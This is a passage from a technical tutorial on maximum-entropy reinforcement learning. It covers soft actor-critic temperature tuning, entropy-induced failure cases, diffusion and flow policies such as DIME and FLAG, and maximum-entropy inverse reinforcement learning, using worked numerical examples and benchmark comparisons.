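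Suppose the Q-values are again 1 and 0, and the target entropy is 0.325, which is the entropy of a policy that chooses the better action with probability 0.9. At α = 1 the entropy is 0.582, above the target, so α falls. At α = 0.1 the entropy is 0.0005, below the target, so α rises. The entropy equals the target at α = 1 / log 9 ≈ 0.455. If all rewards become ten times larger, α settles at 4.55 and the policy stays the same, so the policy no longer depends on the units of the reward.

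The derivation works backwards through the steps and gives each its own α, whereas the implementation uses one α for all steps and takes a single gradient step at a time. The convergence theory for such updates assumes convexity, which neural networks lack, and the support for them is empirical. The user must still choose H̄, and the usual rule of thumb is minus the number of action dimensions. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance* (2023), which concerns an underwater vehicle, follows this rule and sets H̄ to −18 for 18 dimensions. The rule corresponds to an entropy of −1 per dimension, which is the entropy of a uniform distribution over an interval of length 0.37, a little under a fifth of the range from −1 to 1.

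The temperature α is part of the probability model, so tuning it changes the log evidence that the bound approximates. For example, suppose a one-step problem has two actions, with rewards 0 and −1 (after subtracting the maximum) and a uniform prior. The log evidence is then log[½(1 + e^(−1/α))], and the bound equals it under the best policy.

| α | Probability of the better action | Expected reward | Log evidence |
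|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | −0.27 | −0.38 |
| 0.455 | 90% | −0.10 | −0.59 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | −0.00005 | −0.69 |

The policy improves down the table while the evidence falls. A falling bound during training is therefore not a sign of failure, and bounds at different temperatures are not comparable. We also can't learn α by raising the bound, as expectation–maximisation would, because the evidence is highest as α tends to infinity, where every action is optimal under the model. Setting α requires information that the likelihood can't provide, and the entropy target supplies it.

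### Fixing the step size or the critic's error instead

Maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO), from Abdolmaleki and colleagues, starts from the same bound but makes the action prior something to learn. The prior is the current policy π, and q is a separate, improved policy:

J(q, π) = E_q[Σₜ rₜ/α] − KL(q(τ) ‖ p_π(τ))

Expectation–maximisation then alternates between updating q and updating π. The E-step holds π and its ordinary Q-function fixed and maximises the expected Q-value under q. Because a suitable α is difficult to choose, MPO replaces the penalty with a hard limit ε on the average KL divergence from q to π. The solution is q(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/η), where η is a temperature computed from ε. The M-step holds q fixed and fits π to actions weighted by q, with a second KL limit for stability. MPO uses only the values of Q at sampled actions, not its gradient with respect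 to the action.

Because the reference policy changes each round, the policy can lose its randomness. For example, a policy might start by choosing with equal probability between actions worth 1 and 0, with a divergence of 0.1 allowed per round. If the M-step fits exactly, the better action's probability rises from 50 to 72 per cent, then to 90, then above 99. SAC with an entropy target of 0.325 would stay at 90 per cent. MPO's E-step is only partial because it treats Q as constant, although a different q would also change what happens later.

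VIREL, by Fellows, Mahajan and colleagues (2018), sets the temperature to the critic's error, which is the squared gap between the two sides of the ordinary Bellman equation. The target policy is proportional to exp(Q/error), so it is random enough to explore when the critic is poor and becomes deterministic when the critic is perfect. The actor update is the E-step, with the critic held fixed, and the critic update is the M-step, with the actor held fixed. Both updates maximise the same bound, whereas the critic update in SAC has no such interpretation.

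| | SAC with tuned α | MPO | VIREL |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer fixes | Average entropy | Largest change per round | The link from critic error to temperature |
| Does the critic count later entropy? | Yes | No | No |
| Policy at convergence | Random to the chosen degree | May be deterministic | Deterministic |

VIREL's guarantee holds only if the error is zero for every state and action. The algorithm estimates this error from a sample of past experience, so exploration could end too early if the critic is consistent on familiar states but wrong elsewhere. The method also still depends on the scale of the rewards. Fellows and colleagues had to multiply the estimated error by a factor based on the average reward, and performance was poor and unstable without it.

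### The benchmark evidence of 2018

The original experiments used simulated bodies that must learn to run or hop. Haarnoja and colleagues compared SAC with soft Q-learning, with DDPG and TD3, which reuse old data but train deterministic actors, and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which needs fresh data for nearly every update. With five runs per method, SAC matched the others on the easier tasks, and on the harder ones it learned faster and reached better final performance. DDPG made no progress on Ant or on either humanoid. In the second paper, automatic temperature tuning worked well on all the tasks.

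Entropy's contribution to this success is less certain. A deterministic variant of SAC gave far less consistent results between runs on the harder humanoid task, but it also used different exploration noise and target updates, and it performed comparably to SAC on the other tasks. SAC also took its mean action during evaluation instead of sampling one.

The results on real robots were more striking for their time. A small four-legged robot, the Minitaur, learned to walk in about two hours, using 160,000 control steps and no simulation. Although it trained only on flat ground, it could also handle a slope, wooden blocks and stairs. Haarnoja and colleagues credit entropy for this robustness, but they did not train a robot without it for comparison. A three-fingered hand learned to turn a valve from camera images in 20 hours. When given the valve's position directly, it learned in 3 hours, compared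 with 7.4 hours for PPO in earlier work.

Papers on competing methods also reported good results. MPO used the same settings across 18 control tasks and needed fewer than 1,000 trajectories on average to reach its best performance. When Abdolmaleki and colleagues replaced MPO's KL limit with a hand-set entropy bonus, the algorithm worked well only after tuning for each task. VIREL beat SAC on Ant and a humanoid, again over five runs. One of the two winning variants kept its entropy weight constant, so an adaptive temperature cannot fully explain VIREL's advantage. Both variants' critics ignored later entropy, unlike SAC's, and this difference became central to a later criticism of SAC.

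### How entropy at later states misleads earlier choices

Fellows and colleagues had already given a counterexample with two actions. The first earns a reward of 1 and leads to no further choices, while the second earns nothing and leads to a choice among k options that also earn nothing. The entropy of that later choice, log k, can outweigh the reward. With α = 1 and no discounting, three options are enough to make the agent more likely to take the second action. But the example leaves out the uniform action prior, which would cancel the entropy bonus.

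Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, found a problem that the prior cannot remove. In their example, an action is a number from −1 to 1 in every state. At the start, a negative action leads to a "good" state and any other action leads to a "bad" one. In the good state, an action between −0.1 and 0.1 earns a reward of 1, and any other earns −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. The agent should go to the good state and then choose an action between −0.1 and 0.1.

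At α = 1, the maximum-entropy objective favours the bad state. An agent that acts well in the good state spreads its actions over an interval of length 0.2, so it gets a reward of 1 and an entropy of log 0.2 = −1.61, a total of −0.61. In the bad state it can act completely at random, which gives a reward of −1 and an entropy of log 2 = 0.69, a total of −0.31. The good state's reward is higher by 2, but its entropy is lower by log 10 ≈ 2.30. After discounting by 0.99, the soft Q-values at the start are −0.603 for choosing the good state and −0.304 for choosing the bad one. The two choices have equally wide intervals of actions at the start, so the distortion comes entirely from the critic, which adds later entropy to the value of earlier actions as if it were reward.

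When Zhang and colleagues ran SAC on this problem, its mean action settled in the middle of the wrong half, and almost all trajectories ended at −1. PPO, with no entropy bonus, learned the right choice. SAC chose the bad state more often than its objective requires. A gap of 0.3 implies a policy that chooses the bad state 57 per cent of the time, and the gap of 1.2 that Zhang and colleagues calculated from the learned Gaussian policies implies 77 per cent.

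They also prove that such traps can be built at any state of any decision problem with continuous actions. The construction inserts an intermediate state before each possible next state. At each intermediate state, some actions continue as before and the rest end the process. By choosing the widths of these two sets of actions and the final reward, a designer can give each intermediate state any soft value, and so produce any maximum-entropy policy at the original state. The reward-maximising policy stays the same. Doing this at every state can make the maximum-entropy optimum as bad as the worst policy in the original problem. Longer training would not help, because the theorem concerns the optimum. The theorem does not establish how often traps arise in practice.

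Zhang and colleagues compared SAC (with α = 0.2) and PPO on six control tasks, with five runs each. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a track, flying a quadrotor with four independently controlled rotors, and walking with a small quadruped. It did better on Hopper (a one-legged robot), swinging up a two-link arm, and getting round a wall. SAC learned well with a simplified quadrotor.

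The comparison with PPO is weak evidence on its own, since the algorithms differ in much besides entropy. A second critic, trained on the same data as SAC's own but without entropy, gives better evidence. In a state where the vehicle was about to leave the track, this plain critic gave its highest values to a small region of actions that steered back and braked, while SAC's soft critic gave higher values to actions that led further away. The researchers then built a variant, AdaEnt, that compares the two critics over sampled actions in each state and trains the actor on the plain one wherever they differ strongly. The average returns, with standard deviations, were as follows (higher is better).

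| Algorithm | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, α = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, tuned α | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC with AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 ± 453 | −6,083 ± 1,632 | 2,998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-learning with AdaEnt | −2,078 ± 267 | −4,499 ± 864 | 3,116 ± 25 |

AdaEnt helped both algorithms on both tasks that demand precision. For SAC, the gain on the quadrotor is fairly convincing, but the gain on the vehicle is only about one standard deviation. Automatic temperature tuning helped on the vehicle and hurt on the quadrotor. This is unsurprising, because it uses one temperature for all states and so cannot remove entropy only in the states where it is misleading.

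### What defenders of entropy can reply

Lowering the temperature makes the trap less harmful but does not rule it out. In the toy problem, the good state wins once α is below 2 / log 10 ≈ 0.87, and the control experiments used 0.2. Zhang and colleagues correctly point out that a suitable reward for the bad state restores the trap at any temperature. At α = 0.2, however, that reward must be between 0.54 and 1, so falling into the trap loses at most 0.46 in reward. The possible loss grows when more actions must be precise. If four rotors must each stay within a tenth of their range, entropy falls by 4 log 10 ≈ 9.2 at every step, equivalent to 1.84 units of reward even at α = 0.2.

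*Deep Reinforcement Learning* offers a second defence, that the Q-value of a clearly better action can dominate the entropy term. This holds for entropy in the current state, but it does not answer the objection, because the Q-value itself is misleading in the toy problem.

The same distortion can also help. On Hopper, the soft critic favoured a risky forward lean that the plain critic rated poorly at that stage of training, and the lean led to better hopping later. PPO's policy narrowed too soon and stayed trapped in front of the wall. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both cases and do not reject maximum-entropy methods in general.

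A more thorough remedy is to keep entropy in the actor's objective and remove it from the critic's target. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, tested this version, SACLite, in a large empirical study and found that it performed as well as standard SAC or better. They also recommend SACZero, which shifts the entropy reward so that it averages zero. The failures they found in standard SAC came especially from tasks whose episodes can end early, where a positive entropy reward encourages the agent to prolong an episode and a negative one encourages it to end the episode.

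In the toy problem, removing later entropy from the critic raises the probability of the good state from 43 to 88 per cent at α = 1. The drawback is theoretical. Each actor update still maximises a bound for the current state, but the algorithm as a whole no longer maximises the evidence lower bound on trajectories, from which the entropy term came.

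## Policies that generate actions from hidden noise: a second bound for the entropy

The Gaussian policy of soft actor-critic (SAC) has only one peak, even where its target exp(Q/α) has several. If a robot can pass a post on the left or on the right, a Gaussian policy must either cover only one side or put much of its probability on actions that hit the post.

Diffusion and flow models, best known for generating images, can represent action distributions with several peaks. Such a policy draws random noise z and turns it into an action a over several steps. At each step, a neural network adjusts the partly formed action according to the state. A diffusion model also adds fresh noise at each step, whereas a flow model is deterministic once it has drawn z.

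All this noise belongs to the agent, so it says nothing about errors in data, such as a demonstrator's slips.

### Why the entropy is hard to compute

SAC's actor and critic updates both use log π(a | s), which is a short formula for a Gaussian. With a diffusion policy, however, the same action could have come from many values of the hidden noise, and its probability density is an integral over all of them:

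π(a | s) = ∫ π(a | z, s) p(z) dz

With 16 steps and 38 action dimensions, the integral has 608 dimensions. The joint density of the action and all the noise is easy to compute because each step is Gaussian. Only the integral is intractable, like the evidence in ordinary variational inference.

A flow produces each action from only one z, so its density has a formula without this integral. But evaluating the formula takes a lot of computation, and differentiating it takes even more.

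### Bounding the entropy by guessing the noise

The entropy of a pair is the entropy of one member plus the average entropy that remains in the other:

H(a, z | s) = H(a | s) + H(z | a, s)

The last term is the average of −log π(z | a, s), where π(z | a, s) is the exact posterior over the noise that produced the action. Replace this posterior with a helper distribution q(z | a, s) that we can compute, and account for the difference:

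H(a | s) = H(a, z | s) + E[log q(z | a, s)] + E[KL(π(z | a, s) ‖ q(z | a, s))]

Dropping the KL divergence leaves a lower bound:

H(a | s) ≥ H(a, z | s) + E[log q(z | a, s)]

The helper predicts the noise z from the action. If the policy adds noise that never affects the action, the joint entropy rises, but the noise becomes harder to predict and the second term falls by at least as much. The averages are easy to estimate because the z that the agent drew is available.

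For example, let z and e be independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variances 1 and 0.25, and let a = z + e. A Gaussian with variance v has entropy 1.419 + ½ log v in nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms), so the action, with variance 1.25, has entropy 1.531. The joint entropy of a and z is the entropy of z plus that of e, 1.419 + 0.726 = 2.145. Three helpers give the following bounds.

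| Helper's distribution for z | Average log q | Bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 1 (ignores the action) | −1.419 | 0.726 | 0.805 |
| Mean a, variance 0.25 | −0.726 | 1.419 | 0.112 |
| Mean 0.8a, variance 0.2 (exact posterior) | −0.614 | 1.531 | 0 |

When the helper ignores the action, the bound is 0.726 nats, which is the entropy of e and leaves out the variety that comes from z. This is 0.805 nats below the policy's entropy, and the difference is the mutual information between z and a, the amount that knowing one tells us about the other. When the helper is the exact posterior, the bound equals the policy's entropy.

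This bound fits inside the one that SAC maximises. For a single decision with a fixed Q-function,

E[Q] + α (H(a, z | s) + E[log q(z | a, s)]) ≤ E[Q] + α H(a | s) ≤ α log Z(s)

Applying the usual evidence lower bound to log π(a | s) would give an upper bound on the entropy, because entropy is the average of −log π. An agent that maximised this upper bound could raise it by loosening it, without increasing the entropy.

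### DIME: a fixed noising process as the helper

Celik, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DIME*, used this bound to train diffusion policies (the name stands for diffusion-based maximum-entropy reinforcement learning). The policy starts from Gaussian noise aᴺ and produces aᴺ⁻¹, aᴺ⁻², and so on down to a⁰, which is the action the agent takes. Each step is

aⁿ⁻¹ = aⁿ + (βₙaⁿ + 2η²βₙ f(aⁿ, s, n)) δ + Gaussian noise

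where δ is the step size, βₙ sets how much noise enters, η is the spread of the starting noise and f is the neural network. The helper runs in the opposite direction. It takes the finished action and gradually turns it back into noise:

aⁿ⁺¹ = aⁿ − βₙaⁿδ + Gaussian noise

The noising process needs no network of its own, and its density is a product of Gaussians. It resembles the case in the middle row of the table, where the helper follows a simple rule close to the posterior. The policy learns denoising steps that reverse the noising steps, which narrows the gap.

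Diffusion models for images learn by adding noise to real images. Here the target is exp(Q/α)/Z, and nobody has samples from it, although the critic can score any proposed action. DIME therefore generates an action, scores it, and minimises

E[α log π(a⁰, …, aᴺ | s) − α log q(a¹, …, aᴺ | a⁰) − Q(s, a⁰)]

Apart from a constant, this is α times the KL divergence between the whole denoising chain and a noising chain that starts from the target. That divergence is at least as large as the one between the final actions, so reducing it pushes the policy towards the target. The reparameterisation trick lets the gradient pass through the critic and back through every denoising step.

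The rest of the algorithm follows SAC, with the entropy bound in place of the entropy in the critic's target and in the temperature update. When the bound equals the target entropy, the true entropy is at least the target and may exceed it by an unknown amount. Celik and colleagues prove that the exact version of the procedure converges to the best diffusion policy, assuming a finite set of actions.

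DIME was tested on 13 simulated tasks, with ten runs each. The tasks included a humanoid, a dog with 38 action dimensions and a hand with 39. The strongest competitors were CrossQ and BRO, two descendants of SAC that keep its Gaussian policy but train the critic differently. DIME beat every diffusion-based competitor, and it beat the Gaussian methods on 10 of the 13 tasks, though on three of the four dog tasks it only reached the same final level sooner. BRO was slightly ahead on two humanoid tasks, but it made five times as many updates per step as DIME and trained for about 8.5 hours on humanoid running, compared with 4.5 for DIME.

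### FLAG: a small amount of extra noise around a flow

Kim and colleagues avoid sending gradients through the generating steps. In FLAG (flow policy with latent-augmented guidance), a flow turns z into an anchor action T(s, z), and the agent adds a little Gaussian noise e with variance σ²:

a = T(s, z) + e

The worked example has this form, with T(s, z) = z. The flow without e has density

log π̃(a | s) = log p(z) − ∫ tr(J) dt

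where J is the matrix of derivatives of the flow's velocity with respect to the partly formed action. The trace tr(J) measures how fast the flow spreads neighbouring actions apart, which lowers the density. FLAG estimates it without computing the whole matrix, by drawing a random vector ε of +1s and −1s and computing εᵀJε, whose average is the trace.

The agent's actual policy π includes e and has no such formula. FLAG therefore replaces the entropy of π with a cross-entropy, the average of −log π̃(a | s) over actions from π. This equals H(π) + KL(π ‖ π̃), so it overestimates the entropy, whereas DIME's bound underestimates it. In the worked example the cross-entropy is 1.544, 0.013 too high. FLAG's objective is therefore not strictly a lower bound, but a small σ keeps the error small. Kim and colleagues estimated an error of 0.0035 nats after 200,000 steps and 0.0003 after a million, as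 σ² fell from about 0.018 to 0.0026. With σ² = 1, the error would have been 4.6 nats.

Training resembles maximum a posteriori policy optimisation, with an E-step and an M-step:

- E-step: for a state s and noise z, sample eight actions around the anchor. Weight each in proportion to exp[(Q(s, a) − α log π̃(a | s))/λ], where λ = 10α, and take the weighted average as an improved action μ*.
- M-step: train the flow to carry z to μ*. Along the straight line between them the correct velocity is μ* − z, so this is ordinary regression.

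If two sampled actions are 0.1 and 0.3 and their exponents are 0 and 1, the weights are 0.27 and 0.73 and the improved action is 0.246. The critic's target is the same as SAC's, except that log π̃ replaces log π.

The sampling has to be local. When Kim and colleagues kept the same flow and critic but drew the eight candidates from the whole policy, the score on dog running fell from 0.680 to 0.035. Distant candidates differ so much in value that one or two of them receive nearly all the weight.

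The main results after a million steps are below. Dog scores are returns divided by the maximum of 1,000, and hand scores are success rates. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals over ten runs.

| Algorithm | Policy | Dog running | Average of 4 dog tasks | Average of 4 hand tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossQ | Gaussian | 0.467 ± 0.080 | 0.799 | 0.650 |
| DIME | Diffusion | 0.629 ± 0.056 | 0.857 | 0.900 |
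| FLAG | Flow plus Gaussian noise | 0.680 ± 0.062 | 0.879 | 0.933 |

Both methods score well above CrossQ on dog running, but the two methods' intervals overlap. The CrossQ and DIME scores come from the original DIME experiments, so the comparison also mixes runs from two laboratories.

### Are the gains due to richer policies or better entropy estimates?

Neither explanation is clearly established. Better entropy estimates cannot explain an advantage over SAC or CrossQ, because their squashed Gaussian policies already have an exact log-density. DIME uses a lower bound instead of this exact value, and FLAG uses an approximation.

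The best evidence for richer policies comes from Celik and colleagues, who replaced DIME's diffusion policy with a Gaussian one and left the other implementation details unchanged. The diffusion policy achieved a higher return on humanoid running and learned faster on dog running. They attribute this to better exploration, but they tested only two tasks and did not measure exploration separately.

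The comparisons with CrossQ are harder to interpret because DIME and FLAG also use a distributional critic, which predicts a range of possible returns instead of a single value. When Kim and colleagues gave FLAG an ordinary critic, its score on dog running fell from 0.680 to 0.576 (interval 0.440 to 0.673). This removes about half of FLAG's lead over CrossQ, and the intervals overlap. With a smaller critic and without CrossQ's training method, FLAG scored 0.304 and DIME 0.025.

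Direct comparisons with plain SAC are less favourable. *DEFlow* (Ageev, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares SAC, DIME and its own flow policy, also called DEFlow, on five standard locomotion tasks, with three runs each. The richer policies showed no consistent advantage, and SAC had a slight lead in total return. On four of five manipulation tasks, the DEFlow policy had the highest return averaged over training, but at the end of training DIME had the highest success rate on two tasks and SAC on another.

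The advantage was clearer when the task called for several solutions. In one test, an agent had to reach any of four goals and then dock precisely. Ageev and colleagues measured the expected share of the goals the agent would complete in four attempts. An agent that always succeeds at the same goal scores 0.25, and one that always succeeds and chooses evenly among the goals scores 0.684, the maximum. DEFlow had the highest average score in all four versions of the test, and it came close to the maximum when the docking tolerance was loose.

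A rich policy may also help during training without being needed afterwards. Kim and colleagues took a FLAG policy that had learned to trot and fixed z at zero, so that it always chose the same action in a given state. Its score rose from 0.783 to 0.837. Between early training and the end, the policy's score had risen more than eightfold while the spread of its actions barely changed. They conclude that training moved the probability towards better actions without concentrating it. However, they measured spread by standard deviation, which cannot distinguish several peaks from one broad peak.

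Entropy estimates could still explain differences between the latent-noise methods. Dong, Zhang and Cheng (2026) warn in *Mean Flow Policy Optimization* that DIME's bound becomes loose when the policy uses few steps. On humanoid running, DIME performed badly with two steps and improved as the number rose to 16, but using fewer steps also makes the actions less accurate. Dong and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate the density of their own flow policy, and removing this estimate hurt performance on a running task. But their algorithm also uses the density to weight candidate actions, so the result does not isolate the effect of the entropy term.

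DEFlow offers a better test, because it computes the density of the final action directly, up to numerical error. Ageev and colleagues compared it with a flow that had the same network, number of steps and type of density formula, but a simpler rule for taking each step. The simpler flow completed fewer goals when docking was loose, and either favoured one goal or failed numerically when docking was tight, so a correct density formula was not enough on its own to ensure good performance.

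The entropy term itself seems useful. With it, FLAG reached 90 per cent of its peak performance about 10 per cent sooner on one task and 41 per cent sooner on another. But this experiment compares an approximate entropy term with none, so it doesn't show how much a more accurate estimate would add.

The richer policies are also slower. Dong and colleagues measured 0.97 milliseconds per action for DIME and 0.15 for SAC, and DEFlow took about three times as long to train as SAC.

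## Learning the reward from demonstrations: why the objective becomes a max–min problem

The methods so far all rely on an environment that returns a reward after each action. When nobody can write down a reward function, demonstrations can take its place. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) points out that even inserting a peg into a hole has a complicated reward function when only camera images are available.

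The most direct way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the recorded actions. But one small mistake can take the robot to a state the demonstrator never visited, where further mistakes are more likely. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward that explains the demonstrations and trains a policy on that reward. Because the policy practises in the environment, it can learn to recover from its mistakes.

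### The maximum-entropy model of a demonstrator

Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. If every action earns zero, for example, any behaviour is optimal. And if the demonstrator is imperfect, a trivial reward like this may be the only one for which the behaviour is optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with both problems by treating demonstrations as samples from a probability distribution:

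p_θ(τ) = p(s₁) ∏ₜ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × exp(R_θ(τ)) / Z(θ)

R_θ(τ) is the total reward of trajectory τ under a reward function with parameters θ. The partition function Z(θ) sums the numerator over all trajectories so that the probabilities add up to 1. Apart from constants, this distribution is the posterior over trajectories from control as inference, and Z is the evidence. But here we observe the trajectories and have to find the reward.

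Under this model a demonstrator can make mistakes, but each unit of reward lost makes a trajectory less likely by a factor of e. Ziebart and colleagues derived the formula by finding the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the demonstrations' average features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. The parameters θ are the weights of these features in the reward.

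They tested the model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using a road network of more than 300,000 segments. After training on a fifth of the trips, they predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their starting points and destinations. The predicted route matched 78.8 per cent of the distance the driver travelled, compared with 77.7 per cent for the best competing method and 72.4 per cent for the fastest route. The lead over the best competing method was small but statistically significant.

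The competing model bases each choice on the best route available after it and ignores how many good routes there are. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share their first road. The competing model gives the separate route a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third, because the shared road's soft value includes log 2 for the later choice. The same later entropy caused the error in soft actor-critic, but here it makes equally good routes equally likely.

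### Fitting the reward by maximum likelihood

The dynamics do not depend on θ, so we can leave them out of the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations:

L(θ) = E_D[R_θ(τ)] − log Z(θ)

where E_D is the average over the demonstrations. The derivative of log Z is the derivative of Z divided by Z. Differentiating exp(R_θ(τ)) multiplies it by ∇R_θ(τ), so each trajectory's contribution is weighted by its probability under the model:

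∇ log Z(θ) = Σ_τ p_θ(τ) ∇R_θ(τ)

The gradient of the log-likelihood is therefore a difference between two averages:

∇L(θ) = E_D[∇R_θ(τ)] − E_{p_θ}[∇R_θ(τ)]

Following the gradient raises the reward of the demonstrator's behavior and lowers the reward of the behavior the model predicts. The gradient reaches zero when the averages over the demonstrated and predicted behavior agree.

Suppose an expert repeatedly chooses between two actions and picks action 1 in 80 per cent of cases. Let action 1 earn d and action 2 earn 0. Then Z = eᵈ + 1, and

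L(d) = 0.8d − log(eᵈ + 1)

The gradient is 0.8 minus the model's probability of action 1, eᵈ / (eᵈ + 1). It is zero at d = ln 4 ≈ 1.39, where this probability is also 0.8. The log-likelihood there is 1.11 − 1.61 = −0.50 per choice.

### Why the policy has to minimise

With two actions, Z has two terms, which can be added directly. For a road network, Ziebart and colleagues could compute Z by working backwards from the destination. Neither approach is possible for a walking robot with unknown dynamics.

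The evidence lower bound from control looks like a way out. For any policy π,

log Z(θ) ≥ E_π[R_θ(τ)] + H(π)

where H(π) is the policy's entropy summed over the steps, and the constant from the uniform action prior is left out of both sides. When the reward is known, raising the right-hand side is all we need to do. But in the likelihood, log Z has a minus sign, and multiplying an inequality by −1 reverses it:

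L(θ) ≤ E_D[R_θ(τ)] − E_π[R_θ(τ)] − H(π)

Call the right-hand side U(θ, π). It is an upper bound on the log-likelihood, and raising an upper bound does not force up the quantity beneath it. To learn anything about L, we first have to lower U as far as possible by adjusting the policy. Only then does raising U by adjusting the reward raise the likelihood:

max over θ, min over π: U(θ, π)

The reward is therefore chosen to maximise U and the policy to minimise it. Learning the two together does not maximise a single evidence lower bound, unlike expectation–maximisation, where updates to q and to θ both raise the same bound. Minimising U over π is equivalent to maximising expected reward plus entropy, so soft actor-critic can do this step with the current reward.

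If the policy in the two-action example is held fixed at 50/50, its expected reward is 0.5d and its entropy is log 2 ≈ 0.693, so U = 0.8d − 0.5d − 0.693 = 0.3d − 0.693.

| Reward difference d | True log-likelihood | U with the policy frozen at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | −0.50 | −0.28 |
| 3 | −0.65 | 0.21 |
| 10 | −2.00 | 2.31 |

At d = 0 the frozen policy is the best one for the reward, so the bound is exact. At d = ln 4 the bound is too high by 0.22, the KL divergence from the frozen policy to the 80/20 policy. As d increases past ln 4, the true likelihood falls while U rises without limit. U is positive for every d above 2.31, even though the log-probability of a choice between two actions cannot be positive.

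We therefore have to update the policy as the reward changes. If the policy picks action 1 with probability p, the slope of U in d is 0.8 − p. With p fixed, gradient steps move d in one direction forever, up if the policy has lagged behind at 50 per cent and down if it has overshot to 95 per cent. If we instead find the best policy after every step, the slope is the true gradient of L, and steps of size 1 take d from 0 to 0.30, 0.53, 0.70 and on towards ln 4.

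Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues (2019) arrive at the same structure in *VILD*, where they also estimate how skilled each demonstrator is. Their likelihood is a difference between two terms, and they note that Jensen's inequality cannot bound the difference as a whole. So they bound each term from below separately, and the minus sign again produces a max–min problem.

### Demonstrators who face chance

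With random dynamics, even the best policy usually leaves a gap between U and L, because the 2008 model shares the optimism that Levine warns about in exact inference. Ziebart and colleagues offered the model for random dynamics only as an approximation for cases where chance has little effect on behaviour.

In inverse reinforcement learning, this optimism distorts the inferred reward. The hospital robot earns 10 for an on-time delivery, 0 for a late one and 7 if it calls a porter. If it follows the fixed-dynamics policy, it takes the corridor only 0.25 per cent of the time. An observer knows every reward except the one for calling the porter. The corridor looks attractive under the 2008 model because a lucky trip earns 10, so the observer needs a large porter reward to explain why the robot avoids the corridor. The best fit is 13.7, more than the reward for an on-time delivery without help.

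*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) corrected the model by maximising *causal entropy*, the sum of each action's entropy given only what the agent knows when it acts. The solution is the policy from the soft Bellman equations with E[V(s′)]. The soft value of the starting state replaces log Z, and the best policy attains it exactly, so no gap remains in the max–min problem. In the hospital example, the observer now recovers the porter's reward of 7.

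With few demonstrations, the max–min objective can still differ from the log-likelihood of the expert's actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the difference is the sum over steps of V(s′) − E[V(s′)], which measures luck. If the robot takes the corridor, the demonstration adds 3.0 to the max–min objective when it arrives on time and −7.0 when it arrives late. The log-likelihood of the choice is −6.0 in both cases, since the outcome gives no further information about why the robot chose the corridor. The luck term averages out over many demonstrations and is zero when the dynamics are deterministic.

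Ignoring the outcome makes the optimisation harder. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the max–min problem is convex in the reward, so every local optimum is a global one, while the likelihood of the actions is generally not convex when the dynamics are random.

### Guided cost learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, applied the approach to robots with unknown dynamics and used neural networks for the reward. (They write it as a cost, which is the negative of a reward.) Earlier methods usually solved a whole control problem after each change in the reward. Guided cost learning instead takes one policy step at a time:

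1. Run the current policy and add its trajectories to the stored samples.
2. Use the samples and the demonstrations to update the reward.
3. Improve the policy under the new reward, with a limit on the KL divergence from the old policy.

The reward update estimates Z by importance sampling, which averages exp(R_θ(τ))/q(τ) over trajectories drawn from a distribution q. Dividing by q corrects for how often q produces each trajectory. In the two-action example at d = ln 4, the frozen policy gives weights of 4/0.5 = 8 and 1/0.5 = 2, whose average is 5, the correct value of Z. Unlike the plain bound, this estimate can be correct even when the policy is out of date.

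With few samples, however, the logarithm of the estimate is too low on average, by Jensen's inequality. One sample gives an average log-likelihood of −0.28, the same as U. Two samples give −0.39, and more samples bring the average closer to −0.50. If a batch contains only action 2, the estimate of Z is 2 whatever the value of d, so the algorithm can raise the reward of action 1 without penalty. Finn and colleagues report that in small batches the objective "can become unbounded and frequently does in practice". Adding demonstrations to the samples prevents this, because raising their reward then also raises the estimate of Z.

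Importance sampling works best when q is proportional to exp(R_θ(τ)), which is the maximum-entropy policy's distribution. Training the policy therefore improves both the robot's behaviour and the estimate of Z. Finn and colleagues used human demonstrations to teach robots tasks such as placing a dish in a rack, and found that adapting the policy in this way was crucial on complex robots.

### What a discriminator estimates

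A generative adversarial network trains two models against each other. A generator produces samples, and a discriminator estimates the probability D that a given sample is real. In imitation learning the policy is the generator, and the demonstrations are the real data. For a fixed policy with trajectory distribution q, the best discriminator is

D(τ) = p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ))

where p is the demonstrator's distribution. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, replace the unknown p with exp(R_θ)/Z and supply the known q. The discriminator then has only the reward and Z left to learn, and the best Z is an importance-sampling estimate of the partition function. With this Z, they show, the discriminator's gradient for θ is the same as that of guided cost learning.

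The policy's loss in this scheme is the average of log(1 − D) − log D, which works out as

log Z − (E_q[R_θ(τ)] + H(q))

The loss equals the gap between log Z and its lower bound from control, so lowering the loss tightens the bound, as the max–min problem requires.

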